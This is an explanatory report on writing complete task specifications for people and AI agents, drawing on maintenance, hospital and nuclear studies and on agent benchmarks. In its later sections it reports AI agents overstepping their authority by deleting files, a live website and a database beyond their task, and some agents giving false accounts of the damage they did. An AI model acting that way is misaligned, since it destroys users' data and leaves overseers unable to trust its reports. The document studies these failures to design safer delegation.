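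The largest study surveyed 941 maintenance staff at 19 sites in Asia, Latin America, Europe and the United States, and tested several remedies for misunderstanding. According to AeroSafety World, Simplified English "had no consistent effect" for non-native speakers outside the United States, which surprised the researchers. Glossaries and bilingual coaches had no significant effect either. Only translation into the reader's own language helped consistently, and it worked just as well when the technical terms stayed in English.

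*Language error in aviation maintenance* (Drury and Ma, 2005) describes results from 254 staff at nine sites in Chinese-speaking countries, probably part of the same large sample. When the text was harder, readers tended to slow down and keep their accuracy steady. Translation made them about 10% faster. A trial that counts only wrong answers could therefore miss a real benefit of clearer text.

The difference between countries may come from how much English workers encounter outside the document. A non-native speaker at an American airport hears English all day, while a mechanic in Shanghai may see it mainly on the workcard. The researchers tentatively offered a similar explanation. The results support translating a critical instruction when the executor reads another language better, and using controlled English when translation is impractical or the crew speaks many languages.

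Misunderstandings don't necessarily lead to accidents. In the same study, colleagues usually discovered language errors early because the mechanic asked for help or looked puzzled. An AI agent doesn't look puzzled, and the earlier experiments on incomplete instructions show that agents often don't ask for help.

Simplifying a text can also go too far. In a 1976 NASA study that Jahchan and colleagues describe, pilots heard warnings in a synthetic voice, either as keywords ("fuel low") or as sentences ("The fuel pressure is low"). They responded about a second faster to the sentences, even counting the extra playing time, and found the key words in them about 20% more intelligible. The robotic speech of the 1970s may explain part of the effect. Even so, cutting "the" and "is" from an instruction risks making it harder to understand.

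### Checklists and handovers in hospitals

Hospital studies have measured deaths and complications, which matter more than test scores, but their results vary widely. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported results from eight hospitals in eight countries, covering 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

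Ontario later had its hospitals adopt surgical checklists, and David Urbach and colleagues compared outcomes at 101 of them in the three months before and the three months after adoption. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the sample included about 109,000 patients before and 106,000 after. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications barely changed.

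In the Ontario study, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The data are therefore consistent with checklists having a modest benefit or none, but not with the near-halving of deaths in the 2009 study.

The gap is smaller when the eight hospitals are divided by national income. At the four in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was also not statistically significant. At the other four, it fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. Hospitals that start with more preventable deaths have more room to reduce them, and Ontario started with few.

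How fully staff used the checklist may explain more. Haynes and colleagues recorded whether staff carried out six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time. Patients received all six in 34% of operations before the checklist and 57% after. The checklist seems to have changed what staff did, but more than four in ten patients still missed at least one measure. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in over 90% of operations, but this was self-reported, and a nurse can tick a box for a conversation that never took place. Lucian Leape, a specialist in patient safety, argued in an editorial that Ontario's staff had probably not really used the checklist.

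He may be right, but the same argument could excuse any disappointing result. A ministry that orders hospitals to use a checklist needs to know what the order achieves even in hospitals that only pretend to comply, so for its purposes poor uptake is part of the result.

Training differed too. The eight hospitals had volunteered for a research project and received help introducing the checklist, whereas Ontario's had to adopt one by a deadline. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, shows that training alone does not guarantee success. Sewell and colleagues in Britain trained orthopaedic teams with a video and teaching sessions. Deaths fell from 1.9% to 1.6% and complications from 8.5% to 7.6% among 965 operations, but neither change was statistically significant.

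Another study in that review, by Tillman and colleagues in the United States, combined a checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. Deaths did not fall, and infections after heart surgery rose from 7.4% to 13.9%, though not significantly. The review lists nine outcomes for this study. If the checklist did nothing and the nine outcomes were independent, there would be a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) that at least one would look significant. The fall in bowel infections may be real, but it would be unwise to consider it without the other eight outcomes.

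Comparing two periods can also mislead because other things change between them. New surgeons arrive, infection control improves, and staff who know researchers are watching take more care. Of the 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, five were before-and-after comparisons and none was randomised. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links a checklist to 62% fewer deaths at a heart hospital. But the study was retrospective, and patients whose teams had time to complete a checklist may already have been less ill.

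A Norwegian trial dealt with some of these problems by introducing the checklist to surgical departments in random order, so researchers could compare departments with and without it at the same time. Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial covered only two hospitals, but it is better evidence that a checklist can prevent complications than a simple before-and-after study.

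Shift handovers resemble task instructions because one doctor tells another what to watch and what to do. I-PASS is a handover format with five parts in a fixed order: illness severity, patient summary, action list, plans for what might go wrong, and a synthesis in which the receiver restates the main points. A 2014 study by Amy Starmer and colleagues covered 10,740 admissions at nine North American children's hospitals. After they introduced I-PASS, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took no longer than they had before.

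This was also a before-and-after study, but harm that better communication could not have prevented stayed about the same, at 3.0 per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after. That figure should have fallen too if the hospitals had merely been treating healthier patients. Doctors also received workshops, role-play, observation and feedback, so the study supports the whole programme but cannot show how much the five headings would achieve by themselves.

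### Procedures for AI agents

Experiments with AI agents could separate the effect of a procedure's text from the effect of training, because a researcher can run the same model with two versions of the procedure. Few researchers have done this so far. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,811 tasks based on standard operating procedures in ten fields, including aircraft inspection and dangerous goods. A language model drafted the procedures and people checked them. The researchers then made some of the procedures messier by adding redundant detail, outdated alternatives and tools that duplicated one another.

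One type of agent, which only chose tool calls, completed 27% of the tasks on average. Another, ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, completed 48%. When agents had many more tools than they needed, they chose a wrong one nearly every time. All the agents had a procedure, so the scores don't measure the benefit of having one. But they show that a procedure was not enough for the models of mid-2025 to complete the tasks reliably, and that changing the type of agent could nearly double the success rate.

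SOP-Maze, another 2025 test, used 397 tasks from 23 real business procedures. Some tasks required choosing among many options, and others required following a long chain of conditions. Nearly all of the 18 models struggled. Their mistakes included taking the wrong path through the procedure, misreading what a customer meant, and miscalculating times or sums. A clearer layout might help models follow the right path but would do little to prevent calculation errors.

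These scores are out of date. In AM-Bench, from October 2026, agents with full instructions succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Its tasks were different and often shorter, though, so comparing the scores doesn't measure progress since SOP-Bench.

Ye, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter structure in *SOP-Agent*. They wrote each procedure as a graph in which every point is an action and every link is either an IF condition or ALWAYS. The harness tracks the agent's position, shows the agent only the next conditions and actions, and offers only the tools those actions need. An agent at "find the cup" therefore cannot jump ahead to "heat the cup".

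The clearest comparison used 134 tasks in a text-based household game. When given worked examples, GPT-4 completed 119 tasks (88.8%) with the graph and 113 (84.3%) with ReAct alone, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. With the graph but no examples, it scored 80.6%, so a few good examples helped at least as much as the procedure. A third system, AutoGPT, scored 48.5% without examples, but it used a different harness and its score came from an earlier paper.

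The graph helped even less when the route was hard to plan in advance. On 200 questions that required searching Wikipedia, exact answers rose from 44.8% to 46.4%, or about three more questions. Accuracy was 99.8% in a customer service test that Ye and colleagues designed, where the written rules covered the decisions. The procedure's wording had gone through revisions that they call "SOP engineering", so a first draft might do worse.

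In *Agent-S*, Kulkarni (2025) wrote three customer service procedures for an online shop as ordinary text with indented branches. Across 220 simulated conversations with 1,221 steps, GPT-3.5 chose the right next step 56.5% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 97.8%. Both models used the same procedures, so the difference came from the model. Kulkarni did not report results without the indentation, so the study can't show how much the branching layout helped. GPT-4o-mini's score does suggest that a capable model can follow plain indented text without a special format.

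### Error rates in nuclear risk analysis

Nuclear engineers estimate human error rates to work out how often a whole plant might fail. A widely used method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC, NUREG/CR-1278. The handbook includes estimates of the chance that someone will omit a given step of a written procedure. The last column of the table below shows the resulting chance of omitting at least one step in a task of the stated length.

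| How the person uses the procedure | Chance of omitting each step | Steps in the task | Chance of omitting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 steps, check-off used correctly | 0.001 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Up to 10 steps, no check-off or used incorrectly | 0.003 | 10 | 3.0% |
| More than 10 steps, check-off used correctly | 0.003 | 20 | 5.8% |
| More than 10 steps, no check-off or used incorrectly | 0.01 | 20 | 18.2% |
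| Procedure available but not used | 0.05 | 20 | 64.2% |

If each step has a chance *p* of omission and the task has *n* steps, the calculation is:

P(at least one omission) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With check-off, an error rate of 0.3% per step gives a 5.8% chance of at least one error in 20 steps (1 − 0.997²⁰). Without check-off, the rate is 1% per step and the chance rises to 18.2% (1 − 0.99²⁰). On these figures, ticking each step as it is finished prevents about two thirds of the faulty runs. Ticking all the boxes at the end counts as incorrect use, so the lower error rate does not apply.

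The formula assumes that omitting one step doesn't change the chance of omitting another. But omissions often come together. For example, someone who turns two pages at once can skip five steps. At 0.003 per step, a 20-step run has an average of 20 × 0.003 = 0.06 omitted steps. If omissions always came in blocks of five, the same average would mean that only 1.2% of runs had any, but each of those runs would be missing at least five steps. The formula also doesn't account for colleagues who notice an omission, or for a forgotten isolation valve being more serious than a forgotten label.

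The handbook gives each of the first four rates an error factor of 3, so the true rate could plausibly be up to three times higher or lower. For the 20-step task, this gives a range of about 2% to 17% with check-off and 6% to 46% without. These ranges overlap, so the threefold benefit is far less certain than a calculation to one decimal place suggests. The jump in error rates between 10 and 11 steps is also a simplification in the table. People don't suddenly become three times as likely to forget a step when a procedure reaches 11 steps, so splitting it across two sheets wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

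Swain and Guttmann had few error counts from nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from other kinds of work and relied heavily on their own judgement. Their figures are useful for deciding which tasks deserve attention, but they aren't independent proof that check-off works, because they are partly based on Swain and Guttmann's belief that it does.

SPAR-H, a simpler method that Idaho National Laboratory published for the NRC in 2005, starts with a 1% chance of error for a diagnosis and 0.1% for an action. The analyst multiplies the starting chance by factors for stress, training, procedures and other conditions. The table shows the effect of procedures when all the other conditions are normal.

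| Procedure | Multiplier | Error in a diagnosis | Error in an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Available but poor | 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Incomplete | 20 | 20% | 2% |
| Not available | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| Based on symptoms | 0.5 (diagnosis only) | 0.5% | Not applicable |

"Poor" covers faults such as ambiguity and bad formatting, and "incomplete" means that necessary information is missing. SPAR-H therefore treats missing information as four times as dangerous as ambiguity. That fits common sense, since people can often work out an unclear step but can't know a valve number that nobody gave them. However, the multipliers also rest largely on judgement, and their developers compared them with older methods, including THERP, so agreement between SPAR-H and THERP adds little confidence. The halved error rate for symptom-based procedures likewise reflects the reasoning behind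 the changes made after Three Mile Island rather than an experimental measurement.

### Which errors does structure reduce?

Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay (1981), in *Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures*, divided the work of nuclear operators into noticing an emergency, carrying out prescribed actions and choosing a strategy for a new situation. They argued that a procedure directly affects only the prescribed actions. It can remind operators of a forgotten step, put steps in the right order, give the exact control position and warn about a gauge that behaves unexpectedly. They cite an Air Force project in which better-designed procedures reportedly cut maintenance errors to nearly zero. They give no figures for that result, and such procedures should work best for maintenance of known equipment.

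Fuchs and colleagues also separated errors caused by missing information from errors caused by inattention. An extra step helps an operator who never learned that drain D-3 must be open, but an operator who knows this and was distracted needs place-keeping instead.

The experimental results were most consistent for instructions that require the reader to choose which steps apply. Tables and flowcharts reduced wrong answers when the choice depended on several conditions, and Simplified English helped mainly with hard documents. Readers made few errors with easy instructions, so a better format could not prevent many.

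Structure doesn't correct a procedure's wrong content, and it can make the outcome worse because people carry out the mistake more reliably. At Los Alamos, the procedure itself called for the organic absorbent, so a perfect check-off sheet would only have confirmed that workers had added it to every drum. A well-written procedure also can't help an operator who has opened it for the wrong accident, unless an early step checks that it applies.

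Deliberate departures from instructions need a different remedy than clearer text. The US Federal Aviation Administration reports that failure to follow procedures contributes to most accidents and incidents in aviation maintenance, and that the usual response, more training or discipline, has not effectively reduced the problem. These failures can include mechanics who forgot a step, misread it, or skipped it because the right tool was missing, so it would be wrong to blame them all on disobedience. Clearer instructions may help mechanics who misread a step, but those without the right tool need the storeroom to stock it.

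AI agents also depart from procedures. In the household game, Ye and colleagues saw GPT-4 pick up a desk lamp when the procedure told it to pick up the object it had to examine under the lamp. The model seems to have followed its own habits instead of the procedure. A harness that blocks the wrong action can fix this, but rewriting a step that is already clear probably won't.

Fuchs and colleagues wanted engineers to keep analysing the plant and writing a procedure for each new situation they identified, so that operators would face fewer unforeseen ones. They admitted that this analysis is slow and that, until it is complete, operators must rely on their knowledge of the system. Operators trained only to follow procedures will have less of that knowledge.

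## What does a complete specification look like for a person and for an AI agent?

The two specifications below apply the earlier rules on wording, steps and limits to invented jobs. They are not procedures for real equipment, and the first version of each has a gap.

### "Isolate the pump and change the seal"

Pump P-21 moves diesel from a storage tank to a smaller tank that feeds some generators. Diesel is dripping from its mechanical seal, the part that stops liquid escaping where the shaft leaves the casing. The shift supervisor tells a technician to "isolate the pump and change the seal". The technician could reasonably do any of these:

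- Press STOP and start work. A level switch controls the pump, so it could restart while the technician's hand is on the shaft.
- Lock off the electricity but leave the valves open. Diesel would pour out of the storage tank as soon as the pump came apart.
- Lock off the electricity, shut both valves and open the pump. Diesel trapped inside, or leaking past a valve, could spray out.
- Do all of that, but drain the pump and check that it is empty before opening it. This is what the supervisor wants.

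Even specialists use "isolate" to mean several things. *Key aspects of HS(G) 253*, by the HSE inspector Hall, summarises the three grades of isolation in the British guide, HSE's *The safe isolation of plant and equipment* (2006). Positive isolation separates the equipment completely, for instance by removing a length of pipe. Proved isolation relies on shut valves plus a bleed, a small outlet that shows whether the valves are holding. Non-proved isolation relies on shut valves alone. Diesel stored too cool to give off a flammable vapour requires at least proved isolation.

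The US Chemical Safety Board's *Oil Refinery Fire and Explosion* (2005) describes how a crew at the Ciniza refinery in New Mexico opened a pump without proving that it was empty. In April 2004, the crew set out to repair the pump's seal. The operator turned the wrench on the suction valve until it lay across the pipe, which some operators took to mean "shut". But the wrench's collar was on the wrong way round, and the valve was open. The operator and a mechanic locked and tagged it in that position. When the operator disconnected a vent hose, liquid ran out for a few seconds and stopped because debris had plugged the vent line, but the crew believed the pump was no longer under pressure. As they took the pump apart, flammable liquid burst out at about 150 psig, and six people were injured. One mechanic had noticed that the pointer on the valve read "open", but he did not tell the others.

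A full specification for pump P-21 might be:

> **Objective.** Stop the diesel leak at the shaft of pump P-21, so that the pump can return to service today.
>
> **Test of completion.** Put white paper under the seal. Run pump P-21 for 60 minutes with gauge G-21 at 2.8 to 3.2 bar. The repair has worked if no diesel falls on the paper. The shift supervisor decides. IF the paper is wet and you cannot see where the diesel came from, THEN treat the result as inconclusive and call the shift supervisor.
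>
> **Resources and exact targets.** Pump P-21 is the green pump nearest the door. Do not touch pump P-22 beside it. Use seal kit 30-1187, which has fluoroelastomer rings. Do not use EPDM rings, because diesel makes them swell. Bring three padlocks, goggles and an empty 10-litre can with a scale on the side.
>
> **Preconditions.** ☐ You have signed permit 318. ☐ Pump P-22 is running. ☐ The kit's label reads 30-1187.
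>
> **Hazards and limits.** Diesel can burn. Do not use a flame or a grinder in the pump room.
>
> **Authorisation.** Lucia Moreno may isolate and open pump P-21 from 08:00 to 14:00 on Tuesday 8 December 2026. Nobody else may remove her padlocks. Only the shift supervisor may extend the time. If the supervisor does not reply, the time is not extended.
>
> **When to stop and whom to tell.** IF anything differs from this sheet, or a wait lasts more than 30 minutes, THEN press STOP, leave any padlocks on and call the shift supervisor on 4410. Only the shift supervisor may restart the work.
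>
> **Steps.** Tick each step when you finish it. WHEN means wait until the condition is met.
>
> ☐ 1. Press STOP on pump P-21.
>
> ☐ 2. Put breaker B-21 in the OFF position.
>
> ☐ 3. Padlock breaker B-21.
>
> ☐ 4. Press START. IF pump P-21 starts, THEN press STOP and call the shift supervisor.
>
> ☐ 5. Turn suction valve V-41 until the pointer on its stem is at SHUT.
>
> ☐ 6. Turn discharge valve V-42 until the pointer on its stem is at SHUT.
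>
> ☐ 7. Padlock valves V-41 and V-42.
>
> ☐ 8. Put on the goggles.
>
> ☐ 9. Open drain D-21 into the can.
>
> ☐ 10. Open vent V-43.
>
> WARNING: Pump P-21 may still hold diesel at up to 3 bar. The diesel can spray into your face or catch fire.
>
> ☐ 11. WHEN no diesel has come out of drain D-21 for 10 minutes, THEN loosen the four cover bolts by one turn each.
>
> ☐ 12. IF diesel comes out around the cover, THEN tighten the bolts and call the shift supervisor.
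>
> ☐ 13. Change the seal by doing steps 6.1 to 6.9 on the attached page of the maker's manual, then go to step 14.
>
> ☐ 14. Shut drain D-21.
>
> ☐ 15. HOLD POINT: the shift supervisor checks the cover and drain D-21. Do not start step 16 until the supervisor has signed here: ______
>
> ☐ 16. Remove the three padlocks.
>
> ☐ 17. Open valve V-41.
>
> ☐ 18. WHEN diesel without bubbles comes out of vent V-43, THEN shut vent V-43.
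>
> ☐ 19. Open valve V-42.
>
> ☐ 20. Put breaker B-21 in the ON position.
>
> ☐ 21. Press START and do the test of completion.
>
> ☐ 22. Give the old seal to the maintenance engineer. It is the third to fail since June.

The steps come last so that the technician reads the limits and the stop rule before touching the pump. Their order follows NHS Lothian's *Planning and Performing Suitable Isolations Procedure* (2023), in which staff install the isolation, then drain the system, then test.

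Step 22 is there because a new seal may not stop the leak for long. In the year before the fire, the Ciniza refinery issued 23 work orders for seal problems or seizures on the same pair of pumps. CSB criticised the refinery for repeatedly repairing the seals without finding out what was damaging them.

The table shows where the text excludes each harmful reading.

| Harmful reading | What excludes it |
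|---|---|
| Press STOP and start work | Steps 2 to 4 turn off the electricity, lock it off and test the lock |
| Leave the valves open | Steps 5 to 7 shut and lock them, using the pointer rather than the handle |
| Open the pump while it still holds diesel | Steps 9 to 12 drain it and wait |

The last row has a gap. Step 11 requires waiting until diesel stops coming out of the drain, but the flow stops both when the pump is empty and when the drain is clogged, as the vent line was at Ciniza. Gauge G-21 cannot distinguish the two cases because it is on the pipe beyond valve V-42. A reviewer can find gaps like this by asking what each check would look like if the equipment it relies on had failed.

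The pump and the pipes between the two valves hold about 6 litres, so the amount in the can shows whether the drain worked. The repaired step 11 is:

> ☐ 11. WHEN no diesel has come out of drain D-21 for 10 minutes, THEN read the level in the can. IF it is below 5 litres, THEN leave the cover bolts alone and call the shift supervisor. Drain D-21 may be clogged.

Loosening the bolts becomes a separate step, with the warning moved to just before it. This step is still necessary because a leaking valve could supply 5 litres before the drain clogs. If there is pressure behind the cover, some diesel should escape while the bolts are still holding the cover on.

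### "Clean up the old backups"

Server bk-02 has stored a backup of a shop's database, "orders", every night since 1 September 2026. Each backup takes up 8 GB, and the disk is nearly full. The server also has monthly backups, which the accountants must keep until 2033, and another team's backups of a database called "billing". The database administrator tells an AI agent to "clean up the old backups".

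| Reasonable reading | Result |
|---|---|
| Permanently delete every backup over 30 days old | Harm: the accountants and the other team lose data |
| Permanently delete all but the newest backup | Harm: nothing is left to restore if the newest one is damaged |
| Move old backups to another folder on the same disk | No harm, but no extra space |
| Permanently delete the nightly "orders" backups from September and October | What the administrator wants |

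*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of similar requests. For "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder," the proposed action was either to put a file in the Trash for 30 days or to delete it permanently. Across 12 such pairs, models went ahead less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. These figures are rough because some of the pairs also differed in other ways. Three of the models decided correctly at least 97% of the time when a written policy settled the matter, which is a good reason to write one.

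For the backups, it might be:

> **Objective.** Free space on disk "data1" of server bk-02, so that the backup at 01:00 UTC on 10 December 2026 can finish.
>
> **Test of completion.** Folder "/backups/orders/nightly" contains exactly 39 files, and disk "data1" has at least 550 GB free (it has 150 GB now). The database administrator checks both on the server. IF either is false, THEN report it and delete nothing more.
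>
> **Resources and exact targets.** The targets are the 61 files in "/backups/orders/nightly" from "orders-2026-09-01.dump" to "orders-2026-10-31.dump", inclusive. Use only the token in "cleanup.env".
>
> **Preconditions.** The command "hostname" returns "bk-02". No backup or restore is running. The file "/backups/restore-test.log" shows a PASS for a backup made on or after 2 December 2026. IF any of these is false, THEN delete nothing and report it.
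>
> **Hazards and limits.** Deletion on bk-02 is permanent. The accountants need everything in "/backups/orders/monthly". Another team owns "/backups/billing". Delete at most 61 files and run at most 100 commands.
>
> **Authorisation.** You are agent backup-1. You may delete the targets from 13:00 to 15:00 UTC on 9 December 2026, after the approval in step 3. You may read anything on bk-02 and save files in your own workspace. Do not change anything else, and do not pass this task on. Only the database administrator may extend this permission. The administrator or the duty engineer may cancel it. Treat no reply as a refusal.
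>
> **When to stop and whom to tell.** IF a fact you need is missing, THEN look for it on bk-02. IF you find no answer or more than one, THEN ask the database administrator and delete nothing while you wait. Ask for facts and for permission in separate messages. IF a deletion fails or you reach a limit, THEN stop and send the administrator the names of the files you have deleted. Do not try another command or token.
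>
> **Steps.** WHEN means wait until the condition is true.
>
> 1. Save the full names of the targets in "delete-list.txt" in your workspace.
>
> 2. IF the list does not have exactly 61 names, THEN delete nothing, report the number and end the task.
>
> 3. Send the list to the database administrator. WHEN the administrator approves it, THEN go to step 4. IF you have no approval by 14:30 UTC, THEN delete nothing and end the task.
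>
> 4. Delete the files on the list one at a time, by full name.
>
> 5. Report how many files are in "/backups/orders/nightly" and how much space is free on "data1".

The folder name and dates rule out deleting every old backup on the server, and the dates also rule out keeping only the newest one. If the agent moved the files elsewhere on the disk, it would fail the test for free space.

Making the list before deleting anything also prevents a mistake that Liu and colleagues observed. When Gemini 3 Flash was told to archive a file and then delete everything in the folder, it also deleted the archive it had just made.

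The administrator checks the result on the server because an agent's own account can be wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of agents damaging files, and in 11% of them the agent gave a false account. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, so the token in "cleanup.env" should allow deletion only in the nightly folder.

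A colleague who reads the specification notices that it still protects the monthly folder but not the data. The folder contains links to the nightly backups from the first of each month, not copies of them. If the agent deletes the files for 1 September and 1 October, the folder will look the same, but two of its links will point to files that no longer exist.

To fix this, the administrator has to exclude "orders-2026-09-01.dump" and "orders-2026-10-01.dump" from the targets, which leaves 59 files, and change the numbers in the limit, step 2 and the authorisation to match. The folder should end up with 41 files. Deleting 59 files frees 59 × 8 = 472 GB, which leaves 622 GB free and still passes the test. A new step after step 2 would catch other links that nobody remembers: "IF any link on bk-02 points to a file on the list, THEN delete nothing and report the link."

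### How the two versions differ

The technician has to read the sheet beside the pump, perhaps in bad light and with diesel on her gloves. The U.S. Department of Energy guide calls for type that people can read in the worst conditions they are likely to meet. It also calls for each instrument's name as well as its number, so someone who misreads "V-41" can still identify it as the "suction valve". The boxes help her keep her place. The sheet doesn't explain how to fit a padlock, because she already knows how and leaving it out makes the important lines easier to find.

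An agent needs the full path of each file, though not large type. It also needs facts that a colleague would have picked up at work, such as the accountants' deadline. Fortune (2026) describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev's agent was supposed to clean up duplicates. A setup mistake on his new laptop confused the agent about which system was real, and it erased his live website and a database with years of course data. Grigorev would have known which system mattered. The "hostname" check partly defends against this because it catches an agent on the wrong server.

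Explicit boundaries can help, but the size of the effect varies. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmless requests with and without a "Scope of consent" block stating what they were allowed to do. In one scenario, the agent had to tidy a folder where an old-looking file was the only copy of some live passwords, and three of four agents deleted it. Across 76 hand-picked scenarios, one model overstepped in 0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. When the researchers also varied the wording, files and other features at random, the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

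The harness made a bigger difference. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that prompts for approval before continuing. An agent's restricted token and approval step therefore serve much the same purpose as the technician's padlocks.

The agent also needs a limit on effort, since it lacks the everyday cues, such as an approaching lunch break, that prompt a person to stop. UT Austin's course slides *Sequential subagents* build a budget and a stop rule into the four fields that Anthropic uses for subagents. In their example, an agent looking for the cause of an outdated file stops after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes.

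The rule for missing information separates requests for facts from requests for permission because a delegator may answer both with a quick "yes". For example, a "yes" to "May I delete the old copy, and which server is it on?" doesn't identify the server. In Pochampally's tests, a plain "yes" resolved 97.5% of simple requests for permission but was much less reliable when the agent had also asked for a fact.

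The delegator should test this rule by having the agent do the task on a test copy of the server, which is more reliable than asking the agent what it would do. All ten models in Pochampally's study paused to ask less often when doing a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

### When is the full form worth writing?

Engineers already match the grade of isolation to the danger. In the method Hall describes, it depends on the substance, the size and pressure of the pipe, and how many people are at risk. A single shut valve can be enough for two fitters working on a cold-water main. A steam main at 12 bar needs proved isolation. A wide pipe of toxic gas needs complete separation even at 0.3 bar, because a leak could reach people outside the site.

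The length of a specification can depend on similar questions:

| Can someone undo a mistake? | Is it cheap to check in time? | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The exact target and the result you want |
| Yes | No | Also a test of completion, who will do it and by when |
| No | Yes | Also a preview and an approval just before the irreversible step |
| No | No | The full form |

If server bk-02 kept deleted files in a trash folder on another disk for 30 days, the instruction could be shortened to "Move the nightly 'orders' backups from September and October 2026 to the trash on bk-02. Do not touch any other files. Tell me how many you moved." Someone would still have to test the monthly backups within the 30 days, because the nightly ones could not be recovered after that. For a small fountain pump in cold water, "Unplug pump P-3, shut valve V-9 and change the seal, then run the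 pump for ten minutes and look for drips" is enough.

Both short versions still name the target. Ji and colleagues say that naming the exact resource takes the least effort of any measure a user controls, so the name should be the last thing to cut.

People easily overestimate how reversible or checkable a job is. Nobody can take back a password once a stranger has read it, even if the file is easy to restore. A preview and an approval would not have been enough for the permanent deletion on bk-02. The administrator could have read the 61 file names in a minute, but could not have told from them that two of the files were also monthly backups.

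Writing the full specification can also take longer than doing the job. Suppose the backup specification takes an hour to write, and the administrator could delete the files by hand in ten minutes. If approving the agent's list takes two minutes, each run saves eight minutes, and the specification saves time overall only from the eighth run. The administrator should probably delete the files by hand if the cleanup happens only once. A monthly cleanup justifies the effort of replacing the fixed dates and file counts with rules for calculating them.

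For the most dangerous combinations, Hall's table contains advice to think again and look for another way to do the job, instead of a grade of isolation. For the backups, that might mean renting an extra disk, so that nobody has to delete anything before someone has checked what the old files are for.
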